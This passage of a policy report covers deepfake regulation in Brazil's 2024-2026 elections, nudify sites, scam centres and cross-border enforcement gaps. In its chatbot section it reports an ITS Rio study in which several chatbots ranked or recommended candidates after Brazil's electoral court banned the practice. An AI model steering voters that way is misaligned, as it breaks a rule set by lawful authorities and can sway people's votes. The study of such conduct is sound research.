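Singapore and the Philippines both wrote rules on deepfakes before their May 2025 elections. Singapore's parliament passed a law in October 2024 that bans online election advertising in which AI or other digital editing realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they didn't. The ban runs from the formal calling of the election until polls close, and applies whether the fake flatters or harms the candidate. A platform that disobeys an order to remove such a fake risks a fine of up to S$1 million (about US$780,000). The ban covers only candidates, so a deepfake of Suharto would be legal there. In September 2024, the Philippine election commission issued rules that went further on paper. It banned deepfakes in campaigns, required candidates and parties to disclose their use of AI and register their official accounts, and treated violations as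 election offences, which can be punished with prison. After objections, it dropped a plan to make private supporters register too.

### Brazil's 2024 ban

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections, issues the campaign rules by 5 March of each election year, and judges the disputes that follow, an unusual combination of powers. Three of its seven judges come from the Supreme Court. Congress had passed nothing on AI, so the TSE added provisions on it to the campaign rules in February 2024, before that year's municipal elections.

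Campaigns in Brazil had to tell voters when they used AI, and could not use chatbots or avatars to simulate a conversation with a candidate. They could not use deepfakes for or against anyone. The definition covers digitally generated or manipulated audio and video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person "living, dead or fictitious", even with that person's permission. The ban would have covered the Suharto and Karunanidhi videos. A candidate who breaks it can lose their registration or, after winning, their office.

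Santano's *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* is the best-documented attempt to see what happened under these rules. Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, an election-observation group, monitored short videos on TikTok from 4 September to 28 October 2024. Its observers followed 975 accounts of candidates, influencers and media channels, searched for terms such as "deepfakes" together with "election", and received tips from a partner project. They ran suspect clips through TrueMedia, a free detection tool, and ended up with 20 videos they suspected of using AI. Most were jokes, and the observers judged that none had a broad effect on any race.

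Some of the jokes were harmful, including several that depicted a made-up romance between Tabata Amaral and Pablo Marçal, rival candidates for mayor of São Paulo. Santano points out that such content can amount to the crime of political violence against women even when the electoral court has no reason to treat it as propaganda.

Santano concludes that the rules suited the moment, but 20 videos are too few to support that. A search for the word "deepfake" mostly finds videos whose makers or viewers already know they are fake, and it misses convincing fakes that nobody has labeled. The observers chose TikTok partly because Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, the tool that outsiders used to track posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Santano acknowledges that people had to find AI content by hand because there was no automatic way to collect it. The result still suggests that candidates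 in 2024 weren't openly posting large numbers of deepfakes on TikTok.

The courts disagreed about satirical deepfakes. *Inteligência Artificial e Democracia* (2024) examines a case from Icatu, a small town in Maranhão, where the regional court seems to have tolerated a crude satirical deepfake of local politicians. The TSE was stricter. In 2025, one of its judges upheld a fine over a video that faked an endorsement by Donald Trump. On 8 May 2026, the court unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, and confirmed that the ban is "objective", meaning that a fine doesn't require proof that the fake could mislead anyone (TSE, 2026).

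### Resolution 23.755

On 2 March 2026 the court unanimously approved new rules for the general election, after a public hearing and 326 suggestions on the campaign rules alone. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) kept the existing definition of a deepfake and added related duties.

Labels must state that AI made or altered the content and which technology the campaign used. Audio carries the notice at the start, printed material carries it on every page, and pictures carry a watermark. Platforms that sell political advertising must give advertisers a field to declare AI use.

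The best-known addition is a blackout on new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. From 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote such content, even with a label. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, said the aim was to prevent unwelcome surprises in the most critical period.

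Platforms became jointly liable if they don't immediately remove AI content that lacks a label or breaks a ban. They are also jointly liable if they know an electoral judge has ordered content removed and don't immediately remove copies of it, even without a new order. For defamatory AI content, this is stricter than the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platforms. Platforms that want to sell political advertising must also file a compliance plan with measurable targets.

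Companies that offer AI systems may not rank, recommend or favour candidates or parties, even when a user asks. They also may not generate sexual images of candidates. Brazilian law rarely imposes such duties directly on AI companies before any fake is published.

The last important change lets a judge shift the burden of proof when proving digital manipulation would be too burdensome for the complainant. Whoever published the content must then show how they made it and that it is true.

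Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) wrote a careful critique, *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*. They work for the Brazilian organisations ARTIGO 19, Aláfia Lab and IRIS, a research institute on the internet and society. They welcomed the chatbot rules, citing a survey in which 9.7 per cent of Brazilians said they used chatbots as a source of information. They also welcomed the ban on sexual deepfakes, because removing one later does not undo the damage.

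They worried about the burden of proof. Someone who films a real scandal on a phone may have only the video to prove it is genuine, and someone who reposts a clip never had access to the original. A candidate caught on camera could claim the recording was made with AI and leave his accuser to prove otherwise. The article requires the judge to give reasons, which should stop the crudest attempts. But it also requires the publisher to prove that the information is true, which is hard to do in the middle of a campaign.

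They also found the blackout puzzling, because the 2024 rule already banned deepfakes of anyone at any time. Whether the new rule prohibited anything more depended on the definition of a deepfake. Some judges read the definition literally, which would cover any synthetic image or voice in a video. Others thought the content had to look authentic. The court had left the question open in March and had to settle it in the middle of the campaign.

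### Drawing the line in August and September

On 13 June 2026 Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy allied with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, posted an AI video on Instagram. It showed Lula's football team thrashing the team of Flávio Bolsonaro, the likely candidate of the opposition Liberal Party (PL) and son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. The caption linked the Bolsonaros to militias. Farias had about 727,000 followers, and the video had about 30,600 views when the PL complained. The party wanted the video removed, copies blocked automatically and other platforms warned.

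Justice André Mendonça ordered Instagram to remove the post within 24 hours, and on 14 August the full court unanimously upheld the order in TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). Mendonça objected that the figures looked realistic enough to confuse some viewers and that viewers weren't told AI had made the scene. He did not object to the football, the satire or the harsh criticism. He reasoned that people watch short clips quickly and out of context, so a playful tone doesn't remove the risk. He refused the automatic blocking because it could also catch journalism and commentary about the dispute.

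His order lets Farias repost the video with a label, which is odd if the video was a deepfake, because the ban covers deepfakes even when they are labelled. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques noticed this problem. He voted with the others but wrote that the video broke both the labelling duty and the deepfake ban. He argued that making people appear to say things they never said is false whether or not anyone believes it, because voters should decide based on real events.

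Mendonça also explained when criticism becomes an accusation that needs evidence. Calling a candidate tolerant of organised crime is an opinion about his alliances, but saying that he took money from a criminal organisation is a factual claim that needs at least some basis.

In July, at the convention that nominated Flávio Bolsonaro, the PL showed an AI video in which a digital version of his father, Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, endorsed him. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that the rules had not foreseen AI videos at party conventions, and that Nunes Marques, by then the electoral court's president, and the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes took opposite views of what the rules allowed. According to Richter (2026), in *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições*, the electoral judges met behind closed doors on 18 August to work out a common approach and made no official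 statement.

They voted on 1 September, and split. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports three holdings:

- AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording and aims to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or words.
- The ban applies only to electoral propaganda (five votes to two).
- Streaming a party convention online doesn't by itself turn an endorsement made there into illegal early campaigning (four to three).

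By four votes to three, the court then refused the urgent request of Lula's party and its allies to act against the video.

The realism test probably didn't decide this case, since a digital Bolsonaro endorsing his own son is meant to look like Bolsonaro. The other two holdings helped the PL more. They also leave an obvious loophole, because a party can show a deepfake at an internal event and let supporters spread the recording.

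The ruling is hard to reconcile with the unanimous decision of May, which required no proof that a fake could mislead. One seat changed between the two decisions, when Dias Toffoli replaced Justice Cármen Lúcia, who had led the drafting of the 2024 rules. Toffoli voted with the majority. The vote was not simply partisan, since Jair Bolsonaro appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court, but Lula appointed Toffoli.

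A realism test is still the better reading for a democracy, because without it someone could lose office over a cartoon with a cloned voice. But the ban now depends on how convincing a video looks, and honest judges can disagree about that. The table shows roughly where the law stood for the October vote.

| Content | During the campaign | Last 72 hours and the day after |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI video or audio of a person, used as propaganda | Banned, even with a label and consent | Banned |
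| AI video that nobody would take for a real recording | Legal with a label | New ones banned if they show a candidate or public figure |
| AI-made still picture of a candidate | Legal with a label, unless it spreads a seriously misleading falsehood | New ones banned |
| Realistic AI video that isn't propaganda | Outside the deepfake ban | Unclear |
| Private message between people who agreed to receive it | Exempt | Exempt |

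After September the blackout was no longer redundant, because it now covers labelled and unrealistic AI content that is legal during the rest of the campaign. This makes Boselli and colleagues' objection much weaker. Moderators can also apply the blackout more easily, because in those four days they don't need to decide whether a clip is realistic or satirical. They only need to know whether it is new, whether it shows a candidate or public figure, and whether AI made it, which is the hardest to determine.

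### What the October vote produced

Brazil held the first round on 4 October and the runoff, between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, on 25 October. By 21 October the TSE had registered 804 technology-related actions over the presidential race, compared with 325 in 2022 and 388 in 2018, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). Spagnuolo's *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (2026) counted more than 9,500 cases on disinformation and digital propaganda across all of Brazil's electoral courts in the first round, up from 3,400 in the same period of 2022.

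Nobody seems to have published how many of the 804 concerned AI. Some of them arose from the dispute over when a WhatsApp channel counts as part of a campaign. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) gives the closest figure. It reported on 1 September that more than 50 pending cases depended on the deepfake ruling, including cases over videos that simulated endorsements and videos about opinion polls that never took place. Most of the campaign was still to come, so the final number is almost certainly higher, but there is no good way to say by how much. There also doesn't seem to be a total for AI content that the court ordered removed. The number of lawsuits also depends as much on how keen campaigns are to sue each other as on how many deepfakes there were.

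The court had admitted 12 investigations into abuse of power, which can lead to the harshest penalty, loss of office. Lawyers close to the campaigns expect judgments nearer to the 2030 elections, when the winner will have served most of the term.

Platforms did not comply fully. *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação* (Melo, 2026) reports that monitoring found irregular political advertisements and recommendations still online on voting day. Some of the advertisements were scams that imitated the electoral court and told people they could vote over the internet. Such scams don't need AI, and they could be more likely than a fake endorsement to keep someone from casting a valid vote.

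The most detailed evidence comes from a case that Lula's coalition brought against Facebook. The coalition alleged that the company restricted the reach of its posts and neglected its duties on advertisements, fake accounts, synthetic content and its AI tool. The full court imposed 17 orders that ran until the end of the runoff. In TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, the judge in charge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, found afterwards that the company had complied only partly and late, and supported a fine. He held that the end of the election didn't end the case, which is sensible because a platform could otherwise wait until voting ended. But an order fails at its main purpose if a platform obeys it late in a three-week runoff.

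Assessments since the runoff have been limited, and no systematic study of deepfakes in the campaign appears to be public yet. *Eleição de 2026 expõe poder invisível dos algoritmos sobre o voto* (2026), a commentary published by iG, argues that the TSE and the data protection agency should supervise AI together.

### Do chatbots tell people how to vote?

The chatbot rule is the only part of the resolution that researchers tested both before and after it took effect. ITS Rio ran one round of its study, *Boca de IA*, in March 2026, before the rule applied, and another in May, about two months after it took effect. The title is a play on *boca de urna*, the illegal canvassing of voters outside polling stations.

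The researchers opened a new free account on each of seven chatbots and put every question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. In May they asked 12 questions, including who the presidential candidates were, whom to vote for, who would be best for health, the economy or fighting crime, and who was the best candidate for governor in each of five states. One was whether Brazil's voting machines were reliable. They then calculated the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

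| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The average rose after the court banned the practice, but without Meta AI it fell slightly, from 77 to 74 per cent. Meta AI refused all election questions in March, and Meta replaced its underlying model in April. Each chatbot's percentage is also based on about a dozen answers, so one answer moves it by eight or nine points. The results suggest that the rule had little visible effect in its first two months, not that it backfired.

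ITS Rio also used a strict definition, counting any ranking, whatever the criterion, because no court had yet interpreted the rule. Claude told the researchers that it would be wrong to name a best candidate, and then listed the main contenders with their poll numbers. Newspapers publish such lists every day. If the resolution forbids chatbots from doing the same, voters lose a harmless summary and will probably get it from a worse source.

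Other answers were much closer to advice. Asked about crime, Grok singled out Ronaldo Caiado, a former state governor, as having the best proven record of reducing violence. Asked who was the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name and cited his odds on Polymarket, a foreign betting site whose election contracts Brazil had banned in April. The chatbots made factual errors in about 4 per cent of answers in both rounds. In March, Perplexity denied that there was a presidential election in 2026. The errors in May were milder, mostly outdated party memberships.

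DeepSeek halved its share of ranked answers and often sent users to the electoral court's website instead, which shows that compliance is possible. Federal prosecutors have added the May report to one of their case files, but no penalty against a chatbot company seems to be public.

### What a ban can reach

The judges defend a ban mainly as a preventive measure. *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (Coutinho, 2026) reports that Azevedo Marques defended preventive limits on deepfakes in June. Mendonça wrote in an August order that a video spreads fast and its effects are hard to reverse. A correction after the vote is therefore worth very little, and elections, unlike most other settings where deepfakes cause harm, have a fixed end.

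A ban works best against candidates and parties, because they are easy to identify, have money and an office to lose, and have rivals who watch everything they post. In the football case, for example, a deputy posted the video under his own name, the other side complained, and the order covered one link. Even so, the full court confirmed the order two months after the post went up, which would be too late in October.

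The blackout works badly against people who hide what they are doing. Boselli and colleagues think it responds to a 2025 episode in Buenos Aires. Hours before a city election, a deepfake showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn and asking people to vote for a rival. One more prohibition won't deter people who are already willing to deceive voters like this. The blackout can only help by making platforms remove such clips faster, and to do that they have to recognise them as AI.

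Fernando Neisser, who teaches electoral law at FGV São Paulo, told The Rio Times that if users, judges and even the federal police struggle to identify a fake, nobody should expect Instagram to do it. He wants obligations, such as watermarking, placed on the companies that build AI systems. His criticism of the rules is a little too broad, because they forbid AI providers to recommend candidates or generate sexual images of them. But they don't require generators to mark what they produce, and a court that regulates campaigns may not have the power to impose that on a whole industry. Congress has that power. The deepfake working group has requested an identifier in every generator's output, which would fill the gap for companies that comply.

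Private messaging is a larger gap. The resolution exempts messages that people send consensually in private or in restricted groups. This rightly protects ordinary conversation, but it also exempts much of Brazil's political deepfake traffic, because so much campaigning happens on WhatsApp and Telegram. A fake can circulate for days in family groups where electoral judges have no authority and rival campaigns don't see it.

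The distinction between a banned deepfake and labelled AI may not last either. Coura, Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, argue that it made sense when a deepfake altered an existing video and other AI content looked artificial. Generators now produce a realistic person from a text prompt, so the rules treat similar videos differently. The September ruling partly addresses this by considering the result instead of the method. But as the tools improve, more campaign material will be realistic enough to fall under the ban, and a rule that began as an exception for dangerous fakes could end up covering most AI video of politicians. The judges could avoid that by asking whether a video would mislead a reasonable voter, which would allow a clearly labelled and obviously absurd clip, however realistic its graphics. Azevedo Marques would object that any invented speech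 is false. That is true, but voters can cope with a great deal of invention when they know they are watching it.

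## Enforcement gaps and regulatory arbitrage in late 2026

Brazil's election rules work best against people who post under their own names and could lose political office. Most people who make fake nudes or scam videos hide their identities, and their tools often belong to companies in other countries, so strict rules may reach neither the person nor the company.

### Undressing sites that change address

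*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the London-based Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found 181 websites that can turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image or video. They drew about 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That total counts a person once for each site they visited, and it includes face-swapping and photo-editing services with weak safeguards, some of whose users presumably wanted something harmless. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports more than 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten of the biggest undressing sites. By either count the business is large, and prices start at about $1 an image.

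Police rarely know whom to charge. Domain records did not show the owners of 144 of the 181 sites, and the institute could identify only 14 companies, none of them registered in just one country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites has company registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service specify Estonian law. One entity collects the money and another provides the service. A detective in Nigeria or Indonesia would probably need help from two or three foreign governments just to identify the owner.

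Blocking a site is easier, but operators keep spare domains. The institute examined 28 busy sites and found at least 12 groups of domains that seemed to share an operator. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes 20 Facebook pages that advertised ten domains with slightly different spellings, all leading to identical websites. Some of the domains contained code to show automated checkers a harmless page and human visitors the real one, so a ministry that relies on automated scans would probably miss them.

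The sites depend on a few ordinary companies. Cloudflare handles traffic for 104 of the 181, and 65 bought their addresses from Namecheap, a domain seller. Those two companies could disrupt much of the trade at once, although operators could switch providers fairly quickly. Well-known companies do respond to pressure. Apple removed 15 undressing apps and Google seven after researchers reported them, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. The institute could still find such apps in both stores in March 2026, but not in June. Meta has done worse. Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for undressing tools on its services in 2025, despite Meta's promise to act against them. None of the four main governments appears to have ordered a domain seller or a delivery company to cut off an undressing site.

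### Models with no provider

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home needs no website, and no government can make the model's developer refuse a request. Since late 2022, researchers have identified nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable models customised to reproduce a real person's likeness, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

Regulators can still reach the websites that host the files. Hugging Face, the best-known library of AI models, tightened its terms after warnings about models that people had used to make harmful content about young Australians, according to Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action*. The new terms make such models harder for newcomers to get but don't affect copies already downloaded. The institute found that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, mostly share guides and open software, whereas links on X lead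 mostly to commercial sites. Nobody seems to know what share of sexual deepfakes is made with open software rather than on commercial sites, so it is hard to say how much a perfect crackdown on the commercial sites would achieve.

### Private messages and absent platforms

WhatsApp and Telegram differ in what they can do about harmful images, though lawmakers often treat messaging as one problem. WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, so it can't search them for an image and learns of one only when a member of the chat reports it, which sends the company a few recent messages. Ordinary Telegram groups lack end-to-end encryption, so Telegram can read and delete what they contain if it chooses to. The institute found at least 36 Telegram bots that make undressed images and two public channels, each with about 74,000 members, where people share them.

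Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026) reports that a researcher at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) described "a huge jump" in AI-generated sexual images of children on encrypted services. That is plausible, but outsiders also can't count what is shared in private, encrypted groups.

India tried to close the gap in 2021 by requiring large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or the government orders it. WhatsApp challenged the rule, and in 2024 it told the Delhi High Court that it would leave India if forced to break its encryption.

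A platform with no local office can also ignore orders. India requires large platforms to employ compliance staff who live in the country. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X after the company closed its Brazilian office and named no legal representative. More than five weeks later, X had appointed one and paid its fines. Nigeria suspended Twitter, as X was then called, for seven months from June 2021 and made local registration a condition of its return. But the suspension came just after Twitter deleted a post by the president, and the ECOWAS Court later ruled it unlawful.

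Blocking a service works on companies that want to regain access to the country's users. A small AI undressing site can spend less than it would on a lawyer in Lagos and get around the block by opening a new domain for a few dollars.

### Police, evidence and silence

The woman shown in a sexual deepfake can tell police that it is fake, so they usually don't need detection software. To prove who made it, they need to examine phones and get records from companies. In the Assam case, the forensic report on the suspect's devices was still missing eleven months after his arrest.

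India's official detection tools mostly address a different problem. Saakshya, developed by the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras, combines several AI agents to detect deepfakes. AI Vishleshak looks for forged audio and video, and the institute in Kharagpur is working on detecting cloned voices during calls. These tools could help with fraud, fake political clips, and cases where a man claims that a genuine recording of his threats is AI-generated.

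The Indian government doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for any of the three detection tools. The junior minister Jitin Prasada gave none when he listed the tools in Parliament in August 2026, the news agency IANS reported, and no independent test seems to be public. It isn't clear whether any police force uses the tools in investigations. A useful test would show how often each tool labels a genuine recording as fake, especially after WhatsApp has compressed the file. The near-100-per-cent score that the Indonesian police laboratory gave the Prabowo videos doesn't show how often its software is wrong, either.

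Police officers attended India's cybersecurity workshops, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026), but the government's total also includes schoolchildren and teachers, so it doesn't show how many officers were trained.

Many victims never go to the police. They may feel ashamed, fear breaking an obscenity law by showing the picture to others, or expect the police to do little. In India, for example, police opened a formal case on only 2.43 per cent of cybercrime complaints in 2024. No survey appears to measure how many adult victims of sexual deepfakes in the four countries report them, so a rise in complaints could mean more abuse or more trust in the police.

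### What the authorities count

India publishes the most data, but its figures count removal requests and restricted items, not where enforcement falls short. *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026) reports that government departments asked platforms to remove 244,000 items between March and July 2026, or about 1,600 a day. The states made 82 per cent of the requests. *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025.

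The two figures are hard to reconcile because Meta alone restricted about 22 times as much content as officials asked all platforms to remove over a similar period. Meta may count every copy of a listed post, and court orders may account for some of the remaining difference. The government's fact-checking unit has denied claims that Meta blocks content automatically.

Neither figure separates AI content from other content, so a fake nude, a scam advertisement and a joke about a chief minister all count the same. The totals therefore can't show whether the synthetic media rules of February 2026 helped victims, but they do show that the removal system is heavily used. The blocked users in Surya and Usmani's article got no explanation, and one of them was a film critic who had posted satire about a political party in Tamil Nadu.

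The other three countries publish even less data relevant to deepfakes. Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, has taken complaints under the May decrees since October, but no results seem to be public, and nobody reports how often platforms meet the two-hour limit for intimate images. Indonesia's ministry announces individual blocks, and its police announce individual arrests. Nigeria's anti-fraud agency reports total convictions without recording which cases involved AI. None of the four countries publishes a conviction rate for offences involving synthetic media.

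### One fake nude in four countries

Suppose that in December 2026 the classmate uses a paid undressing site run through a company in Belize. He uploads a photo of the 19-year-old student from Instagram and posts the result in a WhatsApp group with 40 members. A friend in the group shows it to her the same evening.

Unlike the family in Assam, she has his phone number, because the group displays it. The fastest remedy is to ask the group's administrator to delete the message for everyone. This requires no law, but the request must come soon enough, and any copies that members have saved or forwarded will remain.

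| Country | Main charges against the classmate | WhatsApp's duty | What can happen to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Pornography, up to 10 years. Article 35, up to 12, if he meant it to look real | Obey a ministry order, normally within 24 hours | The ministry can block it without a judge |
| India | Obscenity, up to 3 years, or 5 if it shows a sexual act | Act on her complaint within 2 hours | A court or the government can have it blocked |
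| Brazil | Sexual montage, 6 months to 1 year. Psychological violence, up to 3 years | Obey a court order. It is unclear whether the 2-hour decree covers private chats | The ANPD can investigate it, and a judge can suspend it |
| Nigeria | Pornographic message, up to 3 years | Remove it within 24 hours of a complaint, under a 2022 code | No dedicated procedure |

The WhatsApp column makes the student's protection look stronger than it is. The company can suspend the classmate's account within two hours of her complaint, but it can't find the picture in other chats or delete it from anyone's phone. Nigeria's 24-hour limit comes from a code of practice issued by its technology agency, NITDA, and the code has much less weight than a statute. The student is better protected in India and Brazil if the picture reaches Instagram, which has two hours to act in both countries.

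Police have no deadline in any of the four countries. In the Assam case they made an arrest within nine days, but the account had 1.4 million followers. Indonesian police took six weeks to arrest the Bandung student over a picture of two presidents. A student whose picture reached 40 people would probably wait longer than in either case. If her case reaches court, the outcome varies widely by country. A Brazilian offence with a one-year maximum normally ends in a settlement, while an Indonesian judge could send the classmate to prison for years.

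In Brazil, members who forward the picture might face only the offences against honour. In the other three, forwarding it is an offence in itself, but police would have to identify everyone who forwarded it and search their phones.

The site's owner remains out of reach in all four countries. Indonesia can keep most of its users off the site, and may be able to charge the owner with supplying a tool made for a crime. Brazil's May decree clearly bans what the site does. But neither country has a way to collect a fine in Belize or arrest someone whose name it doesn't know. The classmate could do it again with just a virtual private network or the operator's next domain.

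### Scam centres that moved

This distance between the law and the toolmaker leads people to suspect regulatory arbitrage, the practice of choosing where to operate or offer a service from to avoid stricter rules. The clearest examples of criminals changing countries are the scam centres of Southeast Asia, many of which hold trafficked workers and force them to defraud strangers online.

UNODC estimates that scams by groups based in the region cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to Fortune. The groups use live deepfake video, cloned voices and AI translation, but no one has worked out how much of the loss is due to AI. When police raided the big compounds in the border areas of Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, the gangs moved abroad or into ordinary villas. UNODC analyst Seong Jae Shin said that "none of the operations stopped."

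Some scam networks moved to Sri Lanka, where they work from beach resorts and office buildings, according to The Straits Times' *Sri Lanka emerging as a new base for Asia's scam networks* (2026). Police there had arrested more than 1,000 people in 2026 by early June (Deccan Chronicle's *Sri Lanka Emerging as a New Base for Asia's Scam Networks* (2026)). Indonesia has also become a destination. Police there arrested hundreds of foreigners after the crackdowns in Cambodia and Myanmar, according to Yuniar's *Police raids reveal Indonesia as new hub for scam, gambling syndicates* (2026). More arrests can simply mean more policing, but investigators in several countries describe the same movement. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, calls the dominant pattern "displacement rather than disruption".

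The gangs' reasons for spreading have little to do with AI rules. Investigators in Sri Lanka pointed to visa-free travel, empty buildings, good telecommunications and an informal system for moving money. GI-TOC's *Scam centres* (2026), a brief by a Geneva-based network that studies organised crime, stresses protection by corrupt officials and how easy it is to set up a new centre, since software, scripts and deepfakes are for sale. In 2025 a UNODC official described the spread as partly natural growth and partly "a hedging against future risks" in case the raids continued (Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*).

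Indian outlet BOOM's coverage of the same UNODC report mentions a shift towards countries with weaker policing and regulation, but the regulation it discusses is mainly of digital finance. A gang that already breaks laws on fraud, trafficking and money laundering has no reason to care whether a country requires labels on synthetic video. The scam centres are good evidence that gangs exploit differences in policing between countries, but no evidence that they exploit differences in AI laws.

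The compounds on the Thai-Myanmar border also harm poorer countries. Rescuers there freed people from over 50 countries, including Brazilians and Nigerians, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company moving to one of the ten countries to escape a rule elsewhere. The site with company papers in England and Belize comes closest to deliberate arbitrage. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue treats such arrangements as evasion, which is a reasonable inference from the structure, but nobody has published an owner's explanation, and companies also choose Belize for tax or privacy.

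### Services that reach in from abroad

Online services very often have users in countries where they have no presence, usually without any intent to evade the law. The owner of an undressing site may never have thought about Nigerian law. A victim needs her government to have some power over the owner, and the best test of whether governments have that power over foreign owners comes from Australia.

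In 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, formally warned a British company whose three "nudify" services were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, and the company withdrew them from Australia (eSafety). In May 2026 eSafety gave a provider in Argentina that had not responded to it 14 days to add age checks, and threatened fines of up to A$49.5 million and removal from search engines, according to Digital Watch's *Australia's regulator targets AI-nudify platform over child safety and deepfake risks*. A provider under such an order, apparently the same one, then blocked Australians from its service and two related ones. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* reports that seven of the most used services have now left Australia or taken steps to comply.

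A regulator can therefore get a foreign operator with no office in the country to act, but this rule covers only children's access. The three British services came back under new owners with age checks, and an adult who passes, such as the 19-year-old classmate, can presumably still use them to make fake nude images of a colleague.

Brazil could try something similar, since its Digital ECA also requires services to protect minors and allows fines and court-ordered suspension. Indonesia can block sites but has nothing quite like the threat to remove them from search results. That threat has some force, but search engines supplied only a quarter of the visits to the ten busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey, while more than half came from people who went directly to the address.

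### Safeguards only where the law requires them

The strongest evidence of regulatory arbitrage concerns Meta, which did not relocate to avoid stricter rules. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine, published a Reuters report on internal Meta documents about scam advertisements, many of which use AI-made celebrity endorsements. According to the documents, Meta could verify the identity of every advertiser in any country within six weeks. It estimated the worldwide cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue, and decided to verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it. Taiwan and Singapore were among the few places with such a requirement.

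Taiwan's regulators first asked for checks on financial advertisers, and Meta asked for more time. They then required checks on all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Meta's tests found that the checks cut scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent in the markets that required them. Taiwan's government reports much larger falls, of 96 per cent for investment scams and 94 per cent for impersonation, but it also scans advertisements with its own software and runs a public reporting portal.

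Many advertisers pick several countries at once, so when Meta's system could no longer show an advertisement in Taiwan, it showed it more often in the others. Nobody had to plan this, because the software spends an advertiser's budget wherever it still can. A document from March 2025 noted that the revenue had moved to the remaining countries and that harm would move too.

Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that verification is "not a silver bullet", that the company uses many other measures, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year. He added that 70 per cent of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified. These are fair points about the overall trend, but they don't refute the finding that one country's rule shifted advertisements to other countries.

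The documents also describe how Meta tried to keep regulators calm. In Japan, where regulators were checking Meta's public ad library for scams, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that the library's users there searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Meta then added the method to a "playbook" for other markets, including India, Brazil and Thailand. Stone replied that ads removed from the library are also removed from the platform. That is true, but the removals went first to the ads that officials were likely to see, so an Indian or Brazilian regulator who checks the library may get a better impression of the platform than ordinary users do.

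Strictly speaking, this isn't regulatory arbitrage, because Meta did not relocate, but the effect on victims is much the same. X made a similar promise in January, when it said that Grok would stop undressing people in places where this is illegal. Indonesians, Nigerians or Brazilians probably saw the advertisements diverted from Taiwan, but Reuters did not report which countries received them.

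## Divergent national rules and global AI governance

Meta could verify every advertiser in Taiwan and skip the checks in most other countries because each government writes its own rules. The ten countries covered here make quite different choices about synthetic media. A UN treaty, regional guides, trade deals and company lobbying now push them in different directions.

### What the countries disagree about

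India, Indonesia and Nigeria mainly regulate content, so someone must remove an illegal picture or face charges. Vietnam's AI law regulates the systems that make pictures and requires a hidden mark on their output, whether or not it is harmful. Brazil started by regulating content and moved towards regulating systems in May 2026, when a decree required AI services to refuse requests for intimate images.

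Governments also differ on who enforces the rules and who must comply. Officials in Indonesia and Malaysia can have a service blocked without a court order, whereas Brazilian law leaves suspension to judges. India and Brazil place most of the duties on platforms, while Vietnam places them on toolmakers and businesses that use AI. The choice of whom to regulate largely determines whether a country relies on removal or labelling, because a platform can delete a picture but a toolmaker can only label it or refuse to generate it.

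| Country | Main target | Who can order removal | Who has the main duty | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Content | The ministry | Online services | Removal, then blocking |
| India | Content | A court or an official | Platforms | Fast removal of unlawful fakes, labels on lawful ones |
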